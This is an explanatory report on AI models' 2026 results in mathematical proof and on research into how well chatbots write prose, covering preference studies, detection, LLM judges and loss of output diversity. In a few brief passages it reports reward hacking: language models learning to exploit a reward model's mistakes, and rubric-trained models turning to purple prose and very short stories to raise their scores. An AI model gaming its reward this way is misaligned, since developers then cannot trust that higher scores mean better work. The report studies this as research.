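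Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, a Bulgarian report on the October announcements, names the three computer scientists as Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams. The physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills result checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They wrote that they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which had not yet appeared. The result covers only half of the official problem, leaving the mass gap open.

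The developers of Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of mathematics, have certified both the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean code. Their certificate is strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, although no person has yet read the whole proof, which runs to 17 million lines. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* claims that nobody outside the team behind the proof had reported checking whether the code states the right problem, but the certificate had already been issued.

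### Solving a stated problem and doing research

In 2026, models did research-level reasoning in the sense of finding a proof that experts had tried and failed to find. The term can also mean choosing a worthwhile question, deciding what would count as an answer and explaining the answer to others. There is much less evidence that models can do these things without people.

Kirgis and colleagues tested a more open kind of task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the original authors may have judged the agents' work by how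 closely it resembled their own. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. But the agents had no equivalent of Lean to check whether an experiment had answered the question, and neither does most research outside mathematics.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small game-like environments without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes information between the model and the game. The same model scored 99.9% that day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, so the difference of 37 percentage points came from the harness. A system that does this well can evidently learn unfamiliar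 rules, but unlike a research field, the environments are small and have goals that a designer chose.

People also did much of the work that led to the Navier–Stokes proof. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to produce blowup with irregular forces. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University built on this with the help of AI, and in August they obtained blowup with smooth forces for two related systems of equations. They published their results just before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on their drafts, and OpenAI said it had not. Lei and Ren describe a real difference between the methods. The earlier constructions amplify ever finer layers of the flow, while OpenAI's pulses correct a vortex that is already collapsing. This suggests that the agents contributed a substantial idea, though OpenAI had chosen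 the problem. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

The division of labour was similar for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, but he distinguishes between having a proof and understanding it. Mathematicians had hardly doubted the hypothesis and mainly wanted to know why it was true. Alpöge expects most of his argument to become unnecessary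 once someone finds a simpler proof.

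## How well do chatbots write prose?

Only readers can judge whether a story is well written, and they often disagree. In a large comparison first published in 2025, readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human passages to those that chatbots wrote from instructions alone, while general readers slightly preferred the chatbots' passages. When researchers fine-tuned a model on a single author's books, both groups preferred its passages. The chatbots in that comparison date from 2024. Newer ones have done well in informal tests with general readers, but there is much less evidence of what experts think of them.

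### Imitating 50 authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers with three chatbots at writing passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of a well-known author such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. Nearly all the writers were students or graduates of leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The instructions for each passage contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what should happen. In the Ottessa Moshfegh passage, for instance, the narrator had to buy a video recorder to tape the news on 11 September 2001 and keep replaying the footage.

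Twenty-eight writers imitated 50 authors, with three writers assigned to each author, which gave 150 human passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote 50 passages from the same instructions. Judges then saw a human passage and a machine passage, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the better-written one. In a separate test they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers from Prolific. They made 10,920 choices in all.

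In the second part of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought the authors' complete works as e-books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each excerpt, and the researchers trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into its author's own words. They left the passages that the human writers had to imitate out of the training data. Each of the 30 models wrote one passage, which was judged against all three human imitations of the same author.

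### From odds ratios to percentages

Chakrabarty and colleagues give their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Their ratio compares the odds that a judge chooses the machine's passage with the odds that a judge chooses the human one. If p is the probability of choosing the machine's passage, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

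Experts judging the quality of the fine-tuned passages chose the machine's passage about 58% of the time. The ratio was 1.87, its square root is 1.37, and 1.37/2.37 is 0.58, which matches the probability given in the paper. Omitting the square root would give 65% and overstate the machine's lead.

| Passages | Question | Experts' odds ratio | Experts chose machine | General readers' odds ratio | General readers chose machine |
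|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The experts preferred the quality of human writing to that of the prompted chatbots by a margin equal to about 177 points on Chatbot Arena's rating scale. They later preferred the quality of the fine-tuned models' writing, but much less strongly. The margin of error for that preference runs from about 52% to 63%, so the experts may have been close to evenly divided on quality, although they clearly found the fine-tuned passages closer to the author's style.

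### How far the result goes

General readers hardly agreed with one another on the quality of prompted passages. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two general readers who saw the same pair of passages would therefore have made the same choice about 55% of the time, compared with about 77% for two experts. General readers slightly preferred the machine's passages on average, but that average is a poor guide to what any one reader will like.

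The human passages were imitations by talented young writers, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o writes better than Margaret Atwood. Chakrabarty and colleagues could not use the originals for comparison because judges might have recognized them. The instructions also supplied the events, so nobody had to invent a plot. A 450-word passage is too short to test whether a writer can develop a character or keep a reader interested for a whole novel.

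The evidence for the fine-tuned models is thinner than the total number of choices suggests, because it rests on 30 machine passages and experts made only 270 of the choices about their quality. The two parts of the experiment also differed in more than training, since the prompted passages came from three chatbots and covered all 50 authors. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing results author by author. Readers chose the fine-tuned passage more often than the prompted one for 24 of the 30 authors, but seven in eight of them were general readers.

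A second paper gives what look like different figures. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, and the fine-tuned machine's passage in 62.2%. This is the same experiment, with the same 28 writers, the same 150 and 90 pairs, and the same ethics approval number. The difference comes from the counting. Three experts judged each pair, and the second paper counts only the majority verdict. If each expert independently chose the human passage 73.5% of the time, the majority would choose it

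3 × 0.735² × 0.265 + 0.735³ ≈ 83%

of the time. The second paper also has only 131 general readers, five per pair, whose majority chose the prompted chatbots in 56% of cases. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence.

### What the two groups looked for

Judges had to explain each choice in a few sentences, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the reasons. General readers tended to praise a passage because it flowed well, was clear or was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, quoted more, and discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives and particular images. Faced with two imitations of David Foster Wallace, one general reader asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace was famous for long sentences, so this reader was objecting to something a faithful imitation would include.

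Many people read for pleasure and have good reason to value clarity, so the difference wasn't simply that general readers had worse taste. But a chatbot that writes smoothly can win their votes without having much of a style, and some experts realized that they too had chosen smoothness over style. In later interviews, 21 of the writers looked at machine passages that they or their colleagues had preferred. One admitted to having been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having passed over something more unusual.

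Experts did not reject all ornate writing. One praised the rhythm of a sentence in which a fine-tuned model, imitating Marilynne Robinson, described an absence "so full of longing it became a presence of its own". The same phrase would probably have seemed absurd in a story about an office move.

### The habits of machine prose

When writers criticize machine-written stories, they tend to mention the same faults. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fabula*, a Google DeepMind paper on a writing tool, list repetition, clichés, too little subtext, and predictable endings with a moral. Chakrabarty and Dhillon add purple prose and unnecessary exposition. An invented passage shows how these faults can occur together:

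> The kitchen still smelled of lavender and regret. Margaret's hands trembled as she unfolded the letter, its edges soft as old promises. Rain tapped at the window like a patient visitor. A wave of grief washed over her, because in all those years her father had never told her that he loved her. Now, at last, he had. Forgiveness, she realized, was not a door but a path. She took a deep breath and stepped into the light.

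| Phrase | Fault |
|---|---|
| "lavender and regret" | It joins a smell to an emotion, a formula that would work equally well with "coffee and loss" |
| "hands trembled", "a wave of grief" | These are stock phrases that would suit almost any sad character |
| "soft as old promises", "like a patient visitor" | The comparisons are decorative and don't help the reader picture the letter or the rain |
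| "because in all those years…" | The narrator explains the grief before the reader has a chance to work it out |
| "not a door but a path" | The story states its moral, and the moral is vague |
| "stepped into the light" | The ending resolves everything at once |

Each sentence is grammatical, and someone reading quickly might find the passage moving. Its main weakness is that nothing in it is specific to this father and daughter. A writer could replace most of it with two sentences: "Her father had written four lines. Three of them were about the boiler." This version never mentions love or forgiveness, but the reader can guess what the fourth line says and why he put it last.

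Clichés explain only part of the experts' dislike. Chakrabarty and colleagues scored every passage with Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Among the prompted passages, experts' odds of preferring a text on quality were about seven times lower if Pangram scored it as certainly machine-written than if it scored it as certainly human. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' preferences, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25.4%. The rest must come from something the researchers didn't measure, perhaps faults that are harder to count, such as the missing subtext.

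### Repeated plots and similar models

A reader may like one chatbot story about a letter from an estranged father, but would probably notice the repetition in fifty stories by the same model. *Echoes in AI*, a 2025 PNAS paper, introduced a measure of how unusual a plot is. According to a summary by Wilkens (2026) in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, the paper found that plot elements in a model's stories often reappear when the model writes again, whereas people rarely come up with one another's plots. Walsh and colleagues found a similar narrowness in poetry when they compared 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by people. The models favoured rhyme, four-line stanzas, iambic metre and a small vocabulary.

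A test like that of Chakrabarty and colleagues misses this kind of repetition, because each judge sees one passage at a time next to a human one. A model could win every comparison with essentially the same story. Repetition can also affect people who use a chatbot as an editor. Asano and Bastos conclude that ChatGPT's editing makes fiction more polished and accessible but removes some of its style, so it reduces variation more than it raises quality. For example, if three drafts deserve 3, 6 and 9 out of 10 before editing and all deserve a 6 afterward, the average is unchanged, but the worst draft is much better and the only excellent one has become average.

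*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models from different companies also converge on similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 single stories and articles by models from 11 companies and asked it to name the company. It was right for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, so those three companies' models must have distinct habits, even if they tell similar stories. For the other eight companies, its accuracy was at most 35%, and it usually mistook texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude's.

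Careful prompting can also produce more variety. Wilkens generated fiction using invented author biographies and compared it with novels by well-regarded human authors. The machine texts were more varied as a group than the human ones and differed only weakly from them in overall vocabulary. He measured variety with a computer program, however, and does not claim that the texts were good.

### Predictability

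*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) measures, sentence by sentence, a model's tendency to choose the expected next event. Sui took stories from *The New Yorker* and from a collection written in workshops by skilled writers. At each point in a story, a model was given the story so far and generated a continuation exactly as long as the real next sentence. Sui then used the same model to calculate how probable each version was. Across 28 models, the human sentences typically had 2.8 to 8.8 times the perplexity of the model's own, where higher perplexity means less probable text.

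Some of this gap is inevitable. A model draws its continuation from its own probabilities, so that text will usually look more predictable to the model than anything written by someone else. Sui therefore relies mainly on a measure that subtracts the probability of a sentence without the story:

log p(sentence | story so far) − log p(sentence)

This is the mutual information score that Li and colleagues used to avoid dull replies, with λ set to 1. It is high when a sentence is much more probable given the story than it would be without the story. In Sui's experiment, the models scored higher than the human writers in every comparison. Their sentences followed from the story more closely than a professional's would, which left less room for unexpected turns.

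The gap was wider for models trained to follow instructions than for the pretrained models they came from, and wider for the *New Yorker* stories than for the workshop stories. Sui found that more surprising text tended to receive higher marks for quality, but with diminishing returns. The correlation doesn't prove that surprise makes a story good, since skilled writers may do several things well at once.

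### Has machine prose improved?

The usual baseline is *Art or Artifice?* (2023), in which professional writers checked stories against a list of creativity tests. According to Wilkens, the models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as those of successful professional authors. Two years later, experts preferred passages by prompted chatbots 27% of the time. These results can't be compared directly because the earlier experts marked whole stories against a checklist, while the later ones compared short passages whose content the researchers had supplied.

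Recent tests with general readers mostly favour the machine:

- In March 2026, the *New York Times* published a quiz with five pairs of passages. More than 86,000 people took part, and they preferred the machine's version 54% of the time, as Chakrabarty and colleagues report in a later edition of their paper.
- The fantasy author Mark Lawrence put eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, four by established authors and four by a chatbot. The 964 voters preferred the chatbot's, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* names the chatbot as ChatGPT 5.
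- Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University compared three stories from literary journals with three by ChatGPT 4.0. Readers rated the machine's stories as better and more absorbing, as described in The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it*.

The first quiz drew so many votes that the 54% is very precise, but only for those five pairs. The essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* explains that Claude Opus 4.5 saw each human passage and wrote its own version. This gave the model a considerable advantage because the human author had already chosen the subject and details, so the quiz tested rewriting more than composition. Even so, the literary pair, based on Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, ended in a 50–50 split. The writer Ben Mauk objected that literature doesn't work by isolated paragraphs, according to SmarterX.

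Sears and Weisberg also gave some stories false authorship labels. Readers rated a story higher if they believed a person had written it, regardless of who actually had. A chatbot's lead in a blind test might therefore shrink or disappear in a bookshop where readers know which books it wrote.

General readers already preferred ChatGPT 4.0, an old model by 2026, so their preferences show little about progress since then. Expert readers would be more informative because they still saw a large gap in 2025. In June 2026, Mirowski and colleagues wrote that they think models' creative writing is improving, but noted that readers have judged stories from a simple prompt worse than human ones. None of these studies repeats the expert comparison with a model released in 2026. Models' prose has probably improved since 2023, but nobody has measured by how much.

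### Whole books

A passage of 450 words is about half a percent of a 90,000-word novel. Over a whole book, a writer has to remember what each character knows, set up events many chapters ahead and vary the pace. In 2025 Chakrabarty and colleagues judged that no model could do this without human help, though people were already assembling books from shorter machine-written pieces. In 2026 Wilkens still saw no proof that a model could produce a good book-length story that reliably followed a given style or cultural setting.

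The company Pageshift Entertainment has tried to train a model to write books. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, started from about 6,000 out-of-copyright novels and other books. A language model divided each chapter into scenes and summarized them. It then combined the scene summaries into chapter summaries, and those into an outline of the book with its main characters and storylines. The researchers trained a new model to reverse these steps, starting from a short request, then writing the outline, filling in the chapters and scenes, and finally producing the human author's text. This is the method that Chakrabarty and colleagues used for single passages, extended to several levels.

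The company claims that its model writes better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. That would be impressive for a small developer, but the company ran the evaluation itself and compared models only with one another. Despite the paper's title, the evaluation doesn't show that readers would choose one of these books over a novel written by a person. Zierstek and colleagues also say that keeping a long text consistent remains a problem.

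### Everyday explanatory prose

Most people ask chatbots for emails, summaries and explanations more often than for novels. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite research showing that, by late 2024, language models had a part in 10% to 24% of the text in areas such as consumer complaints, job advertisements and United Nations press statements. People evidently find the prose usable, but these figures don't measure its quality.

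The qualities that general readers praised in the fiction experiment, such as clarity and organization, matter even more in a manual or a letter to a landlord. Predictability also does less harm there. Sui found a smaller difference between human and machine text outside creative writing. But surprisingly few blind tests have covered this kind of prose. The *New York Times* quiz included a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan, but one passage by a gifted popular science writer can't represent explanations in general.

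Fluent prose can also hide flaws in an explanation. In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize machine-generated ideas from an outline of a text, without its original wording. The program associated machines with claims that went beyond their evidence, and with numbers and methods that lacked the context needed to check them. It associated sources that a reader could look up, and discussion of drawbacks and open problems, with people.

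A chatbot writing an advice column might produce the sentence "Studies show that regular breaks can boost productivity by up to 40%, making them a powerful tool for any team." The sentence is easy to read, but it omits which studies these were, what kind of work they covered, and the range of results behind "up to". A duller sentence about one call centre that tried longer breaks for a month would be more informative. The chatbot learned from web pages, many of which may exist mainly to attract visitors, and it could do better with a careful user. Readers who judge an explanation only by how well it reads will miss this fault.

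### Detection and quality

Programs can now recognize most machine-written prose. In October 2026, Rajendhran and colleagues reported that Pangram 4 flagged all of 50 short stories by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% of 50 stories that people had written from outlines of the machine's stories. In November, Desai and colleagues tested a newer version of Pangram on a wide range of texts, and it detected 97% of those written entirely by machines. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon did equally well when simply asked who had written a text. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 English documents written by people, and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but Gemini's result suggests that the task has become fairly easy for any strong model.

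People with little experience of chatbots find it far harder to tell machine writing from human writing. In two further experiments by Sears and Weisberg, 905 readers saw one human and one machine story and had to pick the one written by a human. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Familiarity with AI systems helped readers choose correctly, but familiarity with fiction didn't.

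The newer models are evidently still easy to recognize, but this is weak evidence of how well they write. A detector learns which features separate machine text from human text, and some of those features may be harmless. Famous novelists are recognizable too, and that doesn't mean they write badly. Desai and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2 on 15 stories published after its training data ended, all by authors with more than a million ratings on Goodreads, and it named the right author every time.

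In the 2025 results, judgments of chatbot prose depended heavily on the reader. Experts disliked the prompted passages that the AI detector Pangram recognized most confidently, while general readers did not mind them. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Passages that escaped detection were not always good, since experts preferred the fine-tuned ones on quality only 58% of the time.

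A flag also can't show who came up with the argument. In August 2026, Pangram classified an opinion article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in the *Wall Street Journal* as entirely machine-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI", and his editor defended the article as his genuine opinion. Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 92% of texts that a model had written from a detailed human outline, so the argument in a flagged text may still be entirely the author's own.

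In 2026, readers alleged that three of the five winning stories in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize were machine-written, and a detector also flagged them, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. The publisher's own check was inconclusive. Desai and colleagues report that the author of one of these stories was later cleared of misconduct and won the overall prize. Whether the detector wrongly flagged an innocent writer's work or correctly identified a machine's help, the flag did not mean that the story was bad, since experienced judges thought it the best in the competition.

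## Why does prose lag behind reasoning?

In July 2025, language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That year, expert readers still strongly preferred passages written by people to those written by prompted chatbots. Researchers, executives and critics have suggested that a program can't check prose as it can check a sum, that people who rate answers may favour familiar wording, that training for mathematics and code may encourage dense text, that companies have concentrated on other skills, and that models have no experience to write from. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they imply different remedies.

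### No answer key for prose

Reasoning models learn from answers that a program can check, but no program can check whether a joke is funny. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, made this argument in an August 2024 post that Willison quotes. He called the reward model used in preference training "just a vibe check", because it scores how much human raters would probably like an answer, not whether the answer achieves its purpose. Developers can't train on it for long before the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Karpathy wrote that nobody had yet convincingly done large-scale reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks such as summarizing an article or telling a joke, and he questioned how anyone could reward them objectively.

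OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model a month later. As Karpathy's argument would predict, progress since then has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the results. But conversation, like prose, has no answer key, and preference training still made InstructGPT far more useful with only contractors' rankings as a guide. An accurate enough judge of writing might do the same for prose, if anyone can build one.

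### How well do models judge writing?

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges of subjective writing preferences. On average, they picked the preferred text 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Reward models averaged 58.2%. The best reward model reached 81.8% on the English texts, so models can learn something about these preferences, though most of those tested had learned little.

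Random mistakes in judging prose partly cancel out over many attempts. A consistent bias towards machine prose is worse because training would reinforce the style that developers want to correct. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote sections of academic papers and also acted as judges. They preferred the machine-written section to the human expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the method of judging. The study assumes that the experts' sections were better, which may not always have been true.

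*LitReview Arena* (2026) avoids this assumption because experts also ranked the texts. They put human literature reviews first, but an LLM judge gave the human reviews a rating of 310 and those of GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490. Under the usual formula, this gap implies that a human review would win about one comparison in 280,000 against GPT-5.2. The judge agreed moderately well with experts about which reviews covered the expected papers, but much less about whether the evidence supported the claims.

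*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people found human and machine stories about equally good, but an LLM judge strongly favoured the machine stories. It gave every machine story full marks for originality, creativity and several other qualities. Such a judge would be useless for the kind of reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score.

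*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed models through the stages of training and found that their stories became more predictable, but their preference for predictable stories barely changed. The models did become worse judges of creativity. When asked which of two stories was more creative, every trained model failed a basic test that both untrained base models passed. One trained model preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself 87% of the time.

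### Training on rubrics

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) used a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge scores separately. The rubric covers six qualities, such as pacing and character, and ten faults, such as clichés and too much explanation. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, on prompts they derived from 1,388 published short stories. For each prompt, the model wrote five stories and Gemini 3 Flash scored them. The training run cost just under $500.

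The researchers had to correct the reward as they went along. Models trained to score well on the positive qualities wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for it. Very short stories also scored too well because they had fewer sentences to find fault with, so the researchers reduced the reward for them.

They also add the published story to each group as a sixth attempt. Suppose the model's five stories score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and the published one scores 0.60. The model's scores have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.071, so its best story has an advantage of 0.10/0.071, or +1.41. The published story would have an advantage of +2.83, but the researchers multiply this by at most 0.4, which leaves at most +1.13. Training therefore makes the published text more probable too, and the model can still learn when its own stories all get similar scores.

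Two people then rated the results without knowing which model had written them. The trained model won 67.5% of its comparisons with the original, counting ties as half wins. With 60 prompts and two raters, the margin of error runs from 55% to 80%. The trained model was about even with a model three times its size. The raters liked its distinctive voice but found the language overloaded and some details contradictory. They did not compare its stories with published ones. GPT-5.4 did score both, and gave its own stories a higher average (72.4) than the published ones (68.7), so even a detailed rubric may not remove a judge's bias.

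In *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a new rubric of about five to eight criteria for each request. The writing model receives the rubric before it starts, and a judge scores its text by the same criteria. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench, a test of 1,000 writing requests, from 0.681 to 0.863, slightly above the 0.859 of Kimi K2, a far larger model. But WritingBench also uses criteria tailored to each request, which favours a model trained to meet such criteria. *Writer-R1* reports that the improvement held with other evaluators, and its checks included four human experts.

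*Aligning Autoresearch* adjusted its rubrics until they ranked human-written sections above machine-written ones, and the rubrics then did the same for papers that had not been used to adjust them. This corrects the bias towards machine text. However, a rubric could separate the two by a habit of human writers that doesn't affect quality, and training on it would then make a model's prose harder to identify as machine-written but no better.

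### Raters who favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference training would narrow a model's writing even if the reward model copied its raters perfectly. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this when they compare answers, the reward will contain a bonus for typical text:

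reward = quality + α × log p

Here p is the probability that the pretrained model gives to an answer, and α is the strength of the bias. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, the ideal result of preference training gives each answer a new probability proportional to

p × e^(reward/β)

Inserting the reward from the first formula turns this into

p × e^(quality/β) × e^((α × log p)/β) = p^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

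If several answers are equally good, e^(quality/β) is the same for all of them and does not affect their relative probabilities. Their new probabilities are therefore proportional to p^g, where g = 1 + α/β. Any bias towards familiar text makes g greater than 1.

Suppose a model can open a story about a lighthouse in three ways that readers would like equally well, and that α equals β, so g is 2:

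| Opening | Before training | Squared | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm is coming | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| A letter arrives | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| A whale washes ashore | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The squares add up to 0.38, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. That column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding. The storm now opens two out of three stories, although no rater thought it better than the whale. The chance that two stories have the same opening rises from 38% to 50%. If g were 5, the storm would open 92% of the stories. Raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature, except that training has built the change into the model.

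To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the pretrained model that supplied the probabilities. This is good evidence that raters reward something correlated with typical text. Some of the effect may reflect clarity rather than bias, since the clearer of two equally correct answers may also be more probable. The estimates also can't be put directly into the formula for g, because they use the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer.

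### Where does the variety disappear?

Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by the Tulu 3 models at several stages of training. It was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after fine-tuning on demonstrations and 10.8% after preference training. Preference training halved the remaining variety, but about 70% of the total loss happened before it. This suggests that raters' taste for the familiar, which should take effect during preference training, is not the main cause of the loss.

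*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) makes a more thorough comparison using Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish every stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, go through the same sequence of training methods with different data. A third, RL-Zero, goes through only reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety each version lost or gained at each stage, averaged over 15 tasks.

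| Version | Demonstrations | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7% | 93% |

Think learned from about 2.3 million demonstrations by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is why it lost so much variety. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned model and learned from a broader mixture of data, which restored some of that variety. Imitating a few similar sources can apparently make a model's answers less varied before any rater has compared them. However, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had been through further training, so they could have passed on a bias from human raters.

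Losing variety does not make each story worse. Think and Instruct both lost about 63% of their variety in creative writing, but an LLM judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept its variety and won only about half of its comparisons. Sharpening is a better explanation for why fifty stories by one model resemble one another than for why an expert would dislike the first one.

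### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt so that the user asks for five answers and a probability for each, optionally adding that every probability should be below 0.10. While the most typical response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, a request for a set of jokes with probabilities is most typically met with a varied set that resembles the range the model learned in pretraining.

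In one example, each story had to begin "Without a goodbye". Three ordinary requests produced three stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized Sampling produced stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed during a dance.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompting, according to a program that compares meanings. With the fully preference-trained Tulu model, it kept 66.8% of the pretrained model's variety, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompting. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of stories at 3.06 with the method and 2.74 without it, and pairs of jokes at 3.01 and 1.83. But asking for five jokes without probabilities already raised the score for jokes to 2.93.

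*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar problem. For simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities in up to 100 answers when the researchers just asked for all of them, compared with 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Much of the diversity therefore seems to come from asking for several answers.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, people rated only variety, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated quality. Its ratings were somewhat lower for writing produced with the basic version of the method, though the drop was smaller for larger models. The experiments show that a user can recover some of the lost variety without retraining the model, but not that expert readers would like the results better.

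### Dense prose

By 2026, users were also complaining that chatbots had become hard to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) investigated whether recent models overuse constructions that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. They studied nine of the larger models: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, GLM-5, and Kimi K2.5. For comparison, they added five small versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3.

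The researchers collected casual conversations on ten topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing the user. They also collected sessions in which the nine larger models looked for bugs in five software projects, and essays by all 14 models on seven school assignments. A program then counted the constructions in the table below. The examples come from the models' replies, and the last column gives a plainer wording.

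| Construction | Example | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | the job that you hate |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
| Thing as the subject of a verb for living beings | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." | We keep returning to the same point. |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | a machine that makes soundtracks for horror films |
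| Long distance between related words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords." | You won't learn any chords while the guitar sits in the corner. |
| Rare word sequences | "verified red" | confirmed to fail |

All of these are grammatical, and most save words, but they make the reader do more work. In the guitar example, the reader must remember "guitar" for eight words before reaching its verb, "teaches".

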